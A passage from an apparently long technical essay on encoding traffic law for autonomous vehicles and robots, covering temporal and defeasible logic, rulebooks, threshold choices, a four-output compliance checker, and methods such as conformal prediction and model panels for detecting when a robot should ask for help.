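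The team first picked out the terms in the rule: distance, preceding, vehicle, generally, large enough, stopping behind. Lawyers then defined these through simpler terms. "Large enough" depends on the stopping distance, which depends on speed, reaction time and braking distance. Braking distance depends in turn on tyres, road surface and weather. The chain of definitions ends at things the team assumed a car's sensors could measure, such as a vehicle's speed. But so many conditions affect braking that the team could only partly define the minimum stopping distance.

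Everyone who uses a definition also has to interpret it the same way. Westhofen and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains a car's vision system only on wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer's definition of a vehicle is broader. Even if the distance rule is written correctly, the car will then behave unlawfully near a rail vehicle.

With the terms defined, the engineer joins them by logic. Traffic rules are often about order and duration, which ordinary logic handles clumsily. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of the field, describe how many groups therefore use temporal logic. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Linear temporal logic deals only with the order of events, while metric temporal logic can also express time limits such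 as "within three seconds". A rule about red lights might look like this:

G (red → (¬enter U green))

The formula means that at every moment (G, for "globally"), if the light is red, the car does not (¬) enter the junction until (U) the light is green. A program can check a planned or recorded path against the formula and return true or false.

The meaning of "until" in this formula determines whether a car that waits forever at a light stuck on red complies. Under the standard definition, the awaited event must eventually happen, so the waiting car violates the formula, just like a car that drives through. Logicians also have a weaker "until" that does not require the event to happen, and under that version the waiting car complies. Neither version gives the car a lawful way past a broken light or produces an output that distinguishes a broken light from a slow one.

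### Exceptions

An engineer can write exceptions into the condition of a rule, but must then rewrite the rule for each new exception. Defeasible logic avoids this by letting a rule's conclusion stand unless a stronger rule defeats it. Bhuiyan and colleagues, in the same proceedings, used it for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The formal version has an unconditional prohibition, a permission that applies if the view is clear and overtaking is safe, and a statement that the permission outranks the prohibition. Their version of Rule 141, on passing to the left of a vehicle, has one prohibition and seven permissions.

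When two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion. It can therefore show which cases the rules do not settle, provided the surrounding software treats a missing conclusion as unsettled. If a programmer checks only whether the logic has derived "forbidden", the software will treat every unresolved conflict as a permission. This adopts the closing rule "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" without anyone having considered it as a legal choice.

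Argumentation, a related method, represents the reasons for and against an action as arguments that attack one another. For the taxi behind the stopped van, one argument is that it may not cross the line because the line is solid. A counterargument is that it may pass because the van is stationary. But the van's driver has just started the engine, which undermines the argument for passing. Unless another argument defeats the one about the engine, the prohibition on crossing applies. The program can keep these arguments as a record of why the taxi waited.

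A system can also apply exceptions after a vehicle has acted. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) simulates vehicles that follow the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions. Monitoring programs log possible violations, and a separate stage checks whether an exception excuses them. This helps with assigning blame and penalties, but a taxi at a solid line has to apply the exception before it crosses.

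Some rankings depend on who gave the instruction. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and found an unstated order among them. People directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. Their advisory program, RoTRA, contains 313 coded rules but not this order, and it does not check whether the actions it recommends conflict. Collenette and colleagues leave that to the car, reasoning that an action the law requires ("must") will take priority over one the Code advises ("should"), and that the car may choose between two clashing "shoulds". The second assumption is less convincing, because two pieces of advice can clash without anybody having decided that either would do.

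### Where the doubt disappears

Engineers supply the terms that a logical formula uses. In the Queensland formalisation, "can safely overtake" is a single term that is either true or false. Another part of the software has to determine which, usually by comparing a distance or a time with a threshold. Most of the legal judgement in the rule lies in the choice of threshold, but the formula does not show whether a court, a traffic engineer or a programmer made that choice.

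RoTRA's output has a similar problem. In one demonstration, a car has come out of fog with its fog lights still on. The program returns four actions, all labelled "must": be considerate to others, drive with care and attention, turn off the fog lights, and do not drive dangerously. A car can turn off its fog lights by operating a switch. Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet have a usable definition of consideration, but the program lists all four actions in the same format.

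In their simulation, one car obeyed only the actions labelled "must". It stopped at red lights but turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The authors judged that this breached the duties of care and consideration, which are also labelled "must" and which the car had been given but could not apply.

An older French program deals with a situation much like the taxi's. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, consider a car stuck behind an unloading truck, beside a continuous line that it may not cross. Their program lets the car cross if the opposite lane is clear and the car's "driver emotion" is "Nervous", which means that the car has waited long enough. While the emotion is "Relaxed", the car waits. They leave the length of the wait to a separate mechanism and regard it as a question for cognitive psychology.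 Whoever sets that length, at 45 seconds for example, decides when breaking a traffic rule becomes excusable. In the program's favour, the rule explicitly marks the manoeuvre as illegal.

Better evidence can improve a threshold. Manas and colleagues report that one group defined a "sufficient" distance using German court decisions and a rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. Another group analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far sideways a car typically moves before it interferes with its neighbours. Case law is a better guide to the law, since common driving habits are not always lawful. With either source, a program that receives only the number will treat it as an exact limit, so that at 100 kilometres an hour a distance of 50 metres complies and 49 is a violation.

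Signal temporal logic makes this less abrupt by returning a margin instead of a plain true or false. A car at 51 metres would pass by 1 metre, and an engineer could treat so small a margin as a warning. But the margin is measured from the chosen threshold, so if the threshold is badly placed, a car can pass by a wide margin and still be driving in a way a court would condemn.

Bhuiyan and colleagues compared human judgements of whether overtaking manoeuvres were legal with those of their program. They designed 40 manoeuvres in eight scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal, and three had values close to the threshold at which the program's verdict changed. Ordinary drivers and experts agreed with the program in 84 per cent of the clear cases and 59 per cent of the borderline ones. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases really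 were borderline, which seems right. But with two possible verdicts, 59 per cent is not much better than chance, and the program's verdicts on these cases were as definite as its verdicts on the clear ones.

### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

A speed limit ought to be the easiest traffic rule to automate, since both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, tested this. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper at Stanford Law School in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). A sensor in a Toyota Prius recorded its speed over an hour-long commute, and a second dataset gave the speed limits. The researchers asked 52 programmers, working independently, to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

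*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes three groups that had to decide how many tickets to issue for the same journey. One group had to enforce the letter of the law, another had to enforce its intent, and the third worked from a written software specification that had passed a legal review. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification reduced the differences within the third group but did not remove them.

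A passage from the paper, reproduced in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), describes some of the choices behind this spread. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a continuous run of them was only one, and whether a longer run was more serious. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a car travels at 68 miles an hour for three minutes where the limit is 65. A program that counts each reading issues 180 tickets, while one that counts the continuous run issues one. A program with a 5 per cent tolerance, which allows speeds up to 68.25, issues none. According to the survey by Manas and colleagues, *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) used the same tolerance in its formalisation of British road rules to match real enforcement.

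The programmers had no doubt about the facts, and "faster than 65" is about as clear as legal language gets, but the law did not say how to count offences in a continuous stream of readings. Police officers with speed guns rarely have to think about this because they take a reading and stop the car, so the gap became apparent when enforcement was automated.

The experiment shows that competent people can turn a simple rule into very different programs while each believes the job is to copy the rule. It concerned enforcement, so it does not show how the 52 programmers would make a car drive. The participants had no legal training, and lawyers might have diverged less. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a later work by the same four authors, argues that some indeterminacy is worth keeping when machines enforce the law. A robot's designers can keep that indeterminacy only if the program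 can express it.

### A checker with four outputs

Westhofen and his colleagues did this by writing each rule twice. One version detects only certain compliance and the other only certain violation. The difficult word in the distance rule was "generally", because nobody can list all the exceptions it allows. The team could say that the rule does not apply in the usual way to vehicles in a convoy and, as a partial definition, that it certainly applies outside a convoy above 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour). If a car follows closely at 5 metres a second as a queue pulls away from a standstill, the gap is too short for certain compliance and the speed is too low for certain violation, so neither version detects anything.

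The team needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 lacked a complete definition, about half of them because the legal concept was vague. But rules share terms, so one incomplete definition can affect several rules, and only 62 per cent of the formalised rules were complete.

The same idea can support a checker with four outputs: permitted, forbidden, facts missing, and rules silent or in conflict. Each open word gets one test for when it certainly applies and another for when it certainly does not, and cases that meet neither test are borderline. The checker applies the rules to every state of the world that fits the robot's sensor readings. It outputs "permitted" if the rules permit the action in all of these states, and "forbidden" if they forbid it in all of them. If the results differ between states, it outputs "facts missing" and names the fact that makes the difference. If the rules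 give no answer or conflicting answers in every state, it outputs "rules silent or in conflict" and names the word or pair of rules responsible.

If the taxi and the stopped van are on a British road with double white lines along its centre, the nearer one solid, Rule 129 of the Highway Code applies. It forbids drivers to cross or straddle the solid line, with a few exceptions. One lets a driver cross it to pass a stationary vehicle, if this is necessary and the road is clear. In defeasible form, this is a prohibition and a permission that outranks it. An engineer and a lawyer might define the permission's three conditions as follows. The figures are illustrative and assume that the taxi needs 8 seconds to pass, in which time an oncoming car at 30 miles an hour covers about 107 metres.

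| Condition | Certainly met | Certainly not met |
|---|---|---|
| The van is stationary | Its speed has been zero for 10 seconds | It is moving |
| Passing it is necessary | It has broken down, and the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line | It is waiting in a queue of traffic, or there is room to pass inside the lane |
| The road is clear | The taxi can see 160 metres beyond the point where it will return to its lane, and no vehicle is coming | A vehicle is coming and is less than 107 metres from that point |

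Small changes in the facts then produce each of the four outputs. In every case below, the van has been stopped for over a minute and the lane is too narrow to pass the van without leaving the lane.

| Situation | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The van has broken down, and the taxi can see 200 metres of empty road | Permitted | All three conditions are certainly met |
| The van has broken down, and a car is coming, 60 metres away | Forbidden | The road is not clear, so the prohibition stands |
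| The van has broken down, and a bend hides everything beyond 50 metres | Facts missing | A car may or may not be coming round the bend |
| The van is in working order, its driver is handing over a parcel at a front door, and the taxi can see 200 metres of empty road | Rules silent | It is open whether avoiding a wait of a minute or so counts as "necessary" |

A cautious taxi stays behind the van in all but the first of these situations, but separate outputs are still more useful than "permitted" or "not permitted" because the next step differs. The oncoming car will be gone in a few seconds, and the taxi can then run the check again. At the bend, a better view would settle the question. With the parcel, somebody has to decide what "necessary" covers.

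If an engineer had defined passing as necessary whenever a van had been "stationary for more than 20 seconds", the result for the parcel van would have been "permitted", and the log would not have shown that the case was uncertain. The two-test version also depends on judgement. A lawyer could object that a breakdown does not make passing necessary if a tow truck is already pulling up, but could now point to the specific table entry in dispute. Widening the grey zone reduces the risk of a wrong answer but increases the number of needless questions, so the tests need revision as courts and experience settle particular cases.

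### Rulebooks and rival routes

The checker can detect a conflict when one rule requires what another forbids. Many conflicts on the road are less direct, because each available route breaks some rule to some degree. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed handling these conflicts with what they called a rulebook. Each rule gives every possible route a violation score, which is zero if the route obeys the rule and rises with the seriousness of the breach. The rulebook also contains a partial order, which ranks some pairs of rules by importance and may leave others unranked.

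Under a rulebook, one route is at least as good as another if, for every rule the first breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule it breaks less badly. When neither route is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not determine which one the robot should take.

Suppose the van has broken down and the law permits the taxi to pass it. But as in the original example, the taxi's operator has told it never to cross a solid line and never to hold up the traffic behind it. Avoiding contact with other vehicles ranks above both instructions, but nobody has ranked the two against each other. The taxi's planner produces four routes.

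| Route | Contact with the van (speed in km/h) | Solid line (metres driven over it) | Hold-up (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Cross the line slowly | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Cross the line briskly | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Wait for the tow truck | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Squeezing past loses to every other route because it does worse on contact, which outranks everything else. Crossing slowly loses to crossing briskly, which scores better on both the line and the hold-up. That leaves crossing briskly and waiting. Crossing briskly is worse by 25 metres of solid line, while waiting is worse by 595 seconds of hold-up, and no higher-ranked rule makes up for either difference. The operator never resolved this conflict between the line and the hold-up.

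If there were a side street just before the van, a detour might break neither instruction and would be better than both routes. The same two instructions can therefore conflict on one street but not on another, and an engineer who reads them in the office may see nothing wrong.

Planners often combine their objectives into a single penalty score instead, and choose the option with the lowest total. If each second of delay adds 1 point and each metre over the line adds 20, crossing briskly totals 505 points and waiting totals 600, so the taxi crosses. At 30 points a metre, crossing totals 755 and the taxi waits. The planner detects no conflict at either setting, because one total is always lower. The engineer who set the points per metre has therefore decided which of the operator's instructions takes priority, without consulting the operator.

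Some later work deliberately removes the unranked pairs. Manas and colleagues describe a version in which every rule is comparable with every other, so the planner can nearly always choose. This is convenient, and may be right for rules whose priority is obvious, such as avoiding a crash before staying centred in the lane. But if an engineer invents the missing rankings just to complete the list, they hide the conflict, as the single cost function does.

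A partial order can't rank the two routes in the example, and it also can't rank two routes when one is better by only 10 centimetres of line and the other by a tenth of a second of delay. Because a planner compares routes many times a second, the taxi would constantly report conflicts unless it had some tolerance for trivial differences. There is also limited evidence of how rulebooks perform across a whole traffic code. Bhuiyan and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say that Censi's group tried its rulebook on three kinds of traffic scenario with 15 rules, and that other countries would need different priorities.

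### Doubts that nobody foresaw

In a 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law, the legal theorist Henry Prakken considered exceptions, rule conflicts and vague terms as obstacles to making cars obey the law. As Collenette and colleagues summarise his analysis, a designer can try to guarantee compliance, use a model of traffic that includes the rules, or train the vehicle to comply. Prakken concluded that the rules need formalising and that the aim should be "safe and anticipatory" driving, rather than moral reasoning about unavoidable crashes. His aim is sensible, but it shows why formalising the rules is hard, because "safe" and "anticipatory" are the kind of vague terms that designers end up replacing with thresholds.

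The October 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues is more encouraging about exceptions than about vagueness. It describes a working method for exceptions, in which a base rule forbids crossing a solid line and a second layer allows a car to go round a stalled vehicle "with caution". The program can then record that a breach was justified. But "caution" is itself vague, so the exception reintroduces the problem of vagueness. Manas and colleagues conclude that formal logic alone is often not enough to handle ambiguities and exceptions, and that designers increasingly need to combine it with machine learning. They also note that most research covers only part of a traffic code.

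McLachlan and colleagues add that the easiest rules to formalise are the technical ones for manufacturers, such as those on brake design. A car can satisfy all of them and still fail to meet the driver's duty of reasonable care. A project can therefore report that it has formalised a high share of the rules even though it has left out the ones needed to decide hard cases.

The main objection to any such checker is that it flags only the doubts its authors foresaw. For example, it can flag a doubtful use of "necessary" only if somebody suspected that the word was difficult and gave it a grey zone.

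The objection claims too much, because rule writers have to foresee the relevant properties but not every combination of them. Twenty yes-or-no properties produce 1,048,576 combinations, and a program can search these for gaps and conflicts, as a person could on paper for the robot at the lift. Collenette and colleagues point out that their own format would allow such a consistency check, although they did not carry one out. A check can find a conflict between a rule on cycle lanes and a rule on ambulances that no rule writer had considered together. Checking gets harder as the rules multiply, and Manas and colleagues warn that the number of states can grow beyond what a formal check can cover.

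It also helps if the tests list only the situations in which "necessary" certainly applies or certainly does not, because any situation the rule writers did not foresee then falls in the grey zone by default. For example, the van might have stopped because its driver felt ill, or because a swan was sitting in front of it. Neither reason is in the table, so the checker returns "rules silent".

The objection does hold when an unforeseen case passes all the tests for a foreseen one. Suppose the van has broken down, the view extends for 200 metres and no vehicle is coming, but a fallen power cable lies across the opposite lane. The table defines "clear" as free of oncoming vehicles, because those are what drivers usually look for. All three conditions are certainly met, so the checker returns "permitted". The same problem arises with Fuller's truck on its pedestal and with the police traffic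 break on Interstate 280, where a slow vehicle and an open lane would have satisfied a rule about overtaking. The rule writers can add cables to the definition afterwards, but it could still miss other unforeseen cases, as happened with Waymo after its first construction-zone update.

A language model that read the law anew in each situation would not depend on a fixed table. Manas and colleagues describe a system that retrieves the relevant traffic laws and has a model interpret them for the planner. They also warn that such models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. Models have improved since then, but nobody can yet prove that a model has read a statute correctly, the way one can check a formula. The survey suggests a compromise in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English that software translates into temporal logic. This makes the translation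 reliable, but it brings back the fixed list of terms, which still does not include the power cable. To detect the cable, the taxi needs something independent of the written rules, such as a learned detector that responds to unfamiliar scenes.

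## Detecting an unsettled case while the robot is working

The fallen power cable passed every test in the taxi's table because nobody had thought to list cables. A detector that runs while the robot is working can catch some of these omitted cases, since it measures the robot's uncertainty instead of checking a list of conditions. Designers have tried measuring uncertainty about the scene, the action and the meaning of the rule.

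### Doubt about the scene

The simplest detector flags low scores on the vision system's labels. If the score for "flashing lights" on a school bus is 0.55, the robot slows down and looks again. The scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the labels are right. Of 1,000 objects that a calibrated system labels "van" with a score of 0.9, about 900 are vans. If only 700 are, a robot that relies on those labels will be wrong about three times in ten instead of once. Engineers can check the calibration against labelled images and rescale the scores without retraining the network.

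Some robots plan with language models, whose scores should be treated with more caution. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about a robot's next move. The model was biased towards options D and E and against A and B, so its scores depended partly on the letter in front of each option.

A single network can also give a high score to an object it was not trained to recognise, because it has to divide its confidence among the labels it has. Designers therefore train several networks from different starting points, show them all the same image and measure how much their answers differ. The networks agree on familiar scenes but often disagree on unfamiliar ones, where nothing in their training pushed them towards a common answer. If three of five networks label a shape in the smoke "lorry" and two label it "fire engine", the robot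 has a reason to hold back. Running five networks takes five times as much computing as running one, and networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

Novelty detection measures how far an image lies from the training images, without using their labels. A network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The detector stores embeddings from ordinary drives and reports the distance between a new embedding and its nearest stored neighbours. It may therefore report a large distance for an image of a cable lying across the road, even though no rule mentions cables.

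Some odd scenes consist entirely of familiar objects. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a car whose display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The lights were real, but they were switched off and being transported. The paper proposes a monitor that regularly describes the robot's observations in words, then uses a language model to check the description for combinations that could mislead the robot. Such a monitor might catch Fuller's truck, since "truck" and "pedestal" are ordinary words that seldom appear together.

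The 2023 work demonstrated its monitor on a reconstruction of the traffic-light scene in a driving simulator. According to *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), monitors of this kind matched human judgement well in experiments on driving and on handling objects. But they depend on the description of the scene, and if it lists a lorry and eight traffic lights without mentioning that the lights are on the lorry, the language model has nothing odd to find. Large models are also slow. The 2025 work therefore looks for odd combinations in the embeddings, which takes less computing and can show where the oddity is in the image. It cites an earlier fast detector, also built on embeddings, that outperformed GPT-4 at detecting failures.

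All these detectors respond to unfamiliar or unclear scenes, but a case can also be unsettled when the scene is familiar and clear. The parcel van whose driver is at a front door looks like any other parked van, and the doubt is about how to apply the word "necessary". Conversely, a marching band in animal costumes would produce a high novelty score, even though the rule against driving into people fully covers it. A robot that relied on novelty alone would fail to notice the doubt about the van and would ask a needless question about the band.

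### Several plausible actions

A robot can also detect an unsettled case by examining its options instead of the scene. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind built a system called KnowNo for situations like this. It asks for help when more than one action remains plausible. To determine which actions are plausible, it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of candidate answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

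KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a confidence for each letter. Before the robot starts work, its designers collect a calibration set of past cases for which they know the correct option. For each case, they calculate one minus the confidence the model gave to that option. A result of 0.05 means the model strongly favoured the correct option, and 0.95 means it nearly ruled that option out.

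With 100 calibration cases, the designers sort the scores from smallest to largest. If they want the set to contain the right option 90 per cent of the time, they multiply 101 by 0.9, which gives 90.9, and round up to 91. The 91st smallest score becomes the cut-off. If that score is 0.78, then in a new case the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.78, or 0.22.

A delivery robot with the instruction "leave it by the door" might then behave as follows.

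| Option | Confidence at a house with two doors | Confidence at a house with one door |
|---|---|---|
| A: front door | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| B: side door | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| C: porch bench | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| D: return to the depot | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Options that stay in the set | A and B | A |
| What the robot does | Asks which door | Goes to the front door |

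The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. Adding the new case's score to the calibration scores makes 101. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st calibration score is therefore 91 in 101, or 90.1 per cent, and whenever that happens the right option stays in the set. Using the 90th score would give 89.1 per cent, just short of the target.

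The argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A weak model gives low confidence to many right answers, which raises the cut-off, lets more options into the set and produces more questions. The target is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With 100 cases, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and with 400 cases about 1.5. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the cut-off until they had a 99 per cent chance of meeting the target with the set they had. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the step at which the model had least confidence in the correct option.

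Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation with a robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position (next to a bowl, without saying on which side). They ran 200 trials of each method on each kind of vagueness, with a target success rate of 85 per cent, and KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. At some success levels, KnowNo reduced requests for help by up to 24 per cent compared with Simple Set, a method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level.

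Asking the language model outright whether it was certain worked well at some success levels, but it didn't let the user choose the error rate. Another method ran the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted the answers. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the correct option, so no threshold could have included it.

The tests on real robots were smaller. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75 per cent. In the other, a mobile robot put away or disposed of things on an office kitchen counter, with a target of 85 per cent.

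| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen counter | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen counter | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen counter | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Help clearly improved the plans. In the kitchen, though, KnowNo completed 76 per cent of tasks against a target of 85, because the guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out its plan. The help rates are high partly because the researchers chose ambiguous tasks. In the kitchen trials without help, the model's first choice was right 62 per cent of the time, while KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of its trials. If the two runs are comparable,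 KnowNo asked in at least 29 per cent of trials even though its first choice was right. Some of those first choices would have been lucky guesses between two bowls, so the share of trials with needless questions could be lower than 29 per cent.

Later work has focused on asking for help less often and on applying the method in new settings. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that conformal prediction yields smaller sets, and reports a consistently lower help rate than the methods it was compared with. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed score with a small network that takes the surroundings into account, and runs on a mobile robot's onboard computer using less than 30 watts. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that follow written directions using their cameras,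 and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies it to translating ordinary language into temporal logic.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of the idea, with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ only slightly. For example, one task is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the other is to pour it into "a mug" when there is also a glass one. About 42 per cent of the pairs depend on a preference, so the robot should ask. The rest depend on common sense or safety, and the robot should usually work out the answer itself, because people do not expect a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

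Ivanova and colleagues tried KnowNo and two related methods with four language models, including GPT-4, and all of them had difficulty. They suspect that the probabilities a model assigns to its next word are a poor measure of its uncertainty. This cannot be the whole explanation, since one of the methods does not use those probabilities. The models are several generations old and the test was entirely in text, so it does not show how a current model on a real robot would do. The result is consistent with the theory, because conformal prediction limits how often the set omits the right option but does not limit how many needless questions the robot asks.

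Conformal prediction also has a more basic limitation as a detector of unsettled cases, because calibration requires a correct answer for every case. The person who said "the bowl" had one of the bowls in mind, so KnowNo can check whether the robot has identified it. With the parcel van, there may be no agreed answer to whether passing is "necessary". Whoever labels that case for the calibration set decides the legal question, and the robot then learns to be confident in that answer. The method suits doubt about what a person meant by an instruction much better than doubt about the law.

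### Doubt about the rule

An engineer could ask a language model whether "necessary" covers the parcel van, and judges have begun asking similar questions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. The paper objects that the question assumes there is one correct answer. A model that has to answer yes or no will do so as readily for a borderline case as for a clear one.

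Asking several interpreters avoids this, because their disagreement becomes the result. The interpreters receive the text of the rule and a description of the case, and each returns a verdict. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure the spread by entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters answers yes, the entropy in bits is

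H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If ten interpreters split 5–5 over the parcel van, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. If they all agree, it is zero. Entropy rises steeply at first, so a single dissenter raises it to about 0.47 bits.

He and colleagues had five language models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For a rule on universal equality and fair treatment, the share exceeded 85 per cent. These figures include a good deal of mild disagreement, because a conversation counts even if only one of the five models dissents, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

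Some of the disagreement came from differences in how the models read rules, which most tended to read broadly. When the researchers told all five models to follow the same approach, such as a narrow reading of the words or a broad reading of their purpose, disagreement usually fell. They also had a model rewrite five disputed rules, and disagreement among 12 ways of reading them fell below 0.1 bits for every rule. He and colleagues warn that a rule everybody reads the same way may still not match what its author intended.

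Asking a model how ambiguous a rule is works less well than having it judge cases as a range of people and measuring how much they disagree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, compared both approaches with human disagreement. They wrote 20 policies on speech at universities and recruited people across the political spectrum to apply them to 20 real controversies, with 30 people for each policy. Then they had a language model play a range of people and judge the same cases. Disagreement among the simulated people correlated at 0.48 with disagreement among the real ones, while the model's direct ratings of ambiguity were only weakly related to it. In a second set of policies, designed so that firm wording concealed real disputes, direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. Because Dong and colleagues built that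 set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, the result doesn't show how often such ratings fail.

Their method also asks each reader whether the rule permits the act and whether it prohibits it. For example, a ban on using AI for homework does not prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself, but it does not expressly permit it either. Asking both questions can help a robot identify why a case is unsettled. If most readers answer no to both, the rule probably has a gap. If half say the rule permits the act and half say it prohibits it, they are probably disagreeing about what a word means.

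Measuring disagreement among models would be of little use if models and people disagreed about different cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* by repeating text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each study. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, two randomly drawn models disagreed an average of 7.5% of the time on texts the students classified unanimously and 25% of the time on texts that divided them. The contrast was nearly the same in the other seven. When the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of the disagreement in that task had come from the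 instructions.

There is also a little evidence that ratings can predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal, who had a language model score prediction-market contracts for clarity. When they compared a contract that later led to a dispute with one that did not, the disputed contract had the lower score about three times in four.

However, a panel's verdicts can differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance cases, such as whether a satellite navigation unit is a car "accessory", and worded each question in nine ways. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and case produced the same verdict all nine times. Some wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome wordings, only 33 per cent of combinations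 produced the same verdict every time. GPT-4 came closest to human opinion, matching the majority in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered".

These were older models, and some had no training beyond predicting text. More recent ones are steadier. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models judged Korean customer-support dialogues against written rules. When a model judged the same request three times, its agreement with itself ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, again on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement between models from different companies was lower, between 0.55 and 0.78 depending on the language of the rules and on whether the models gave reasons first. When a customer mentioned an exception only indirectly, the share of literal readings ranged from 43 per cent for one model to 92 per cent for another.

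Asking one model several times would therefore miss much of the disagreement. It is better to ask several different models, each in several wordings. A change in one model's verdict when only the wording changes is noise. If each model gives the same verdict across wordings but the models differ from one another, the rule is more likely to leave the case open.

A question can have an answer even when interpreters disagree about it, as Dworkin argued about lawyers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) studies contracts, where there is consensus that an interpreter should look for the term the parties would have written. The researchers could therefore check interpretations against the terms the parties did write, and they found that interpreters can recover those terms from the surrounding text. An operator's instructions may be similar, since somebody wrote them for a purpose that the rest of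 the document reveals. If so, a good interpreter might settle the case without asking the operator.

All the findings about interpreters in this part come from text, and none of the studies put a panel on a moving robot. Speed would be a difficulty, because a taxi approaching a police traffic break at 60 miles an hour cannot wait several seconds for ten verdicts, though one behind a parcel van can. Engineers could instead run the panel beforehand on thousands of written scenarios and use the disagreements to set the grey zones of the four-output checker.

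### Unfamiliar cases and shared mistakes

The argument about ranks assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a taxi company calibrates its planner on 400 ordinary freeway encounters, none of which includes a traffic break. The planner then meets patrol cars weaving across the lanes and gives "overtake the slow vehicle" a confidence of 0.96. Only that option stays in the set, so the car does not ask for help. The guarantee does not cover this case. Some versions of conformal prediction handle changed conditions, but they generally need information about how the conditions changed. A novelty detector can help by warning that a case lies outside the calibration set, but it may miss an unusual case that looks ordinary.

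A guarantee of 90 per cent overall does not mean 90 per cent for every kind of case. If the rules leave 20 of 1,000 encounters unsettled, the target permits 100 failures, so the robot could miss all 20 and still meet it. Designers could calibrate separately on unsettled cases, but only if they had already collected enough of them.

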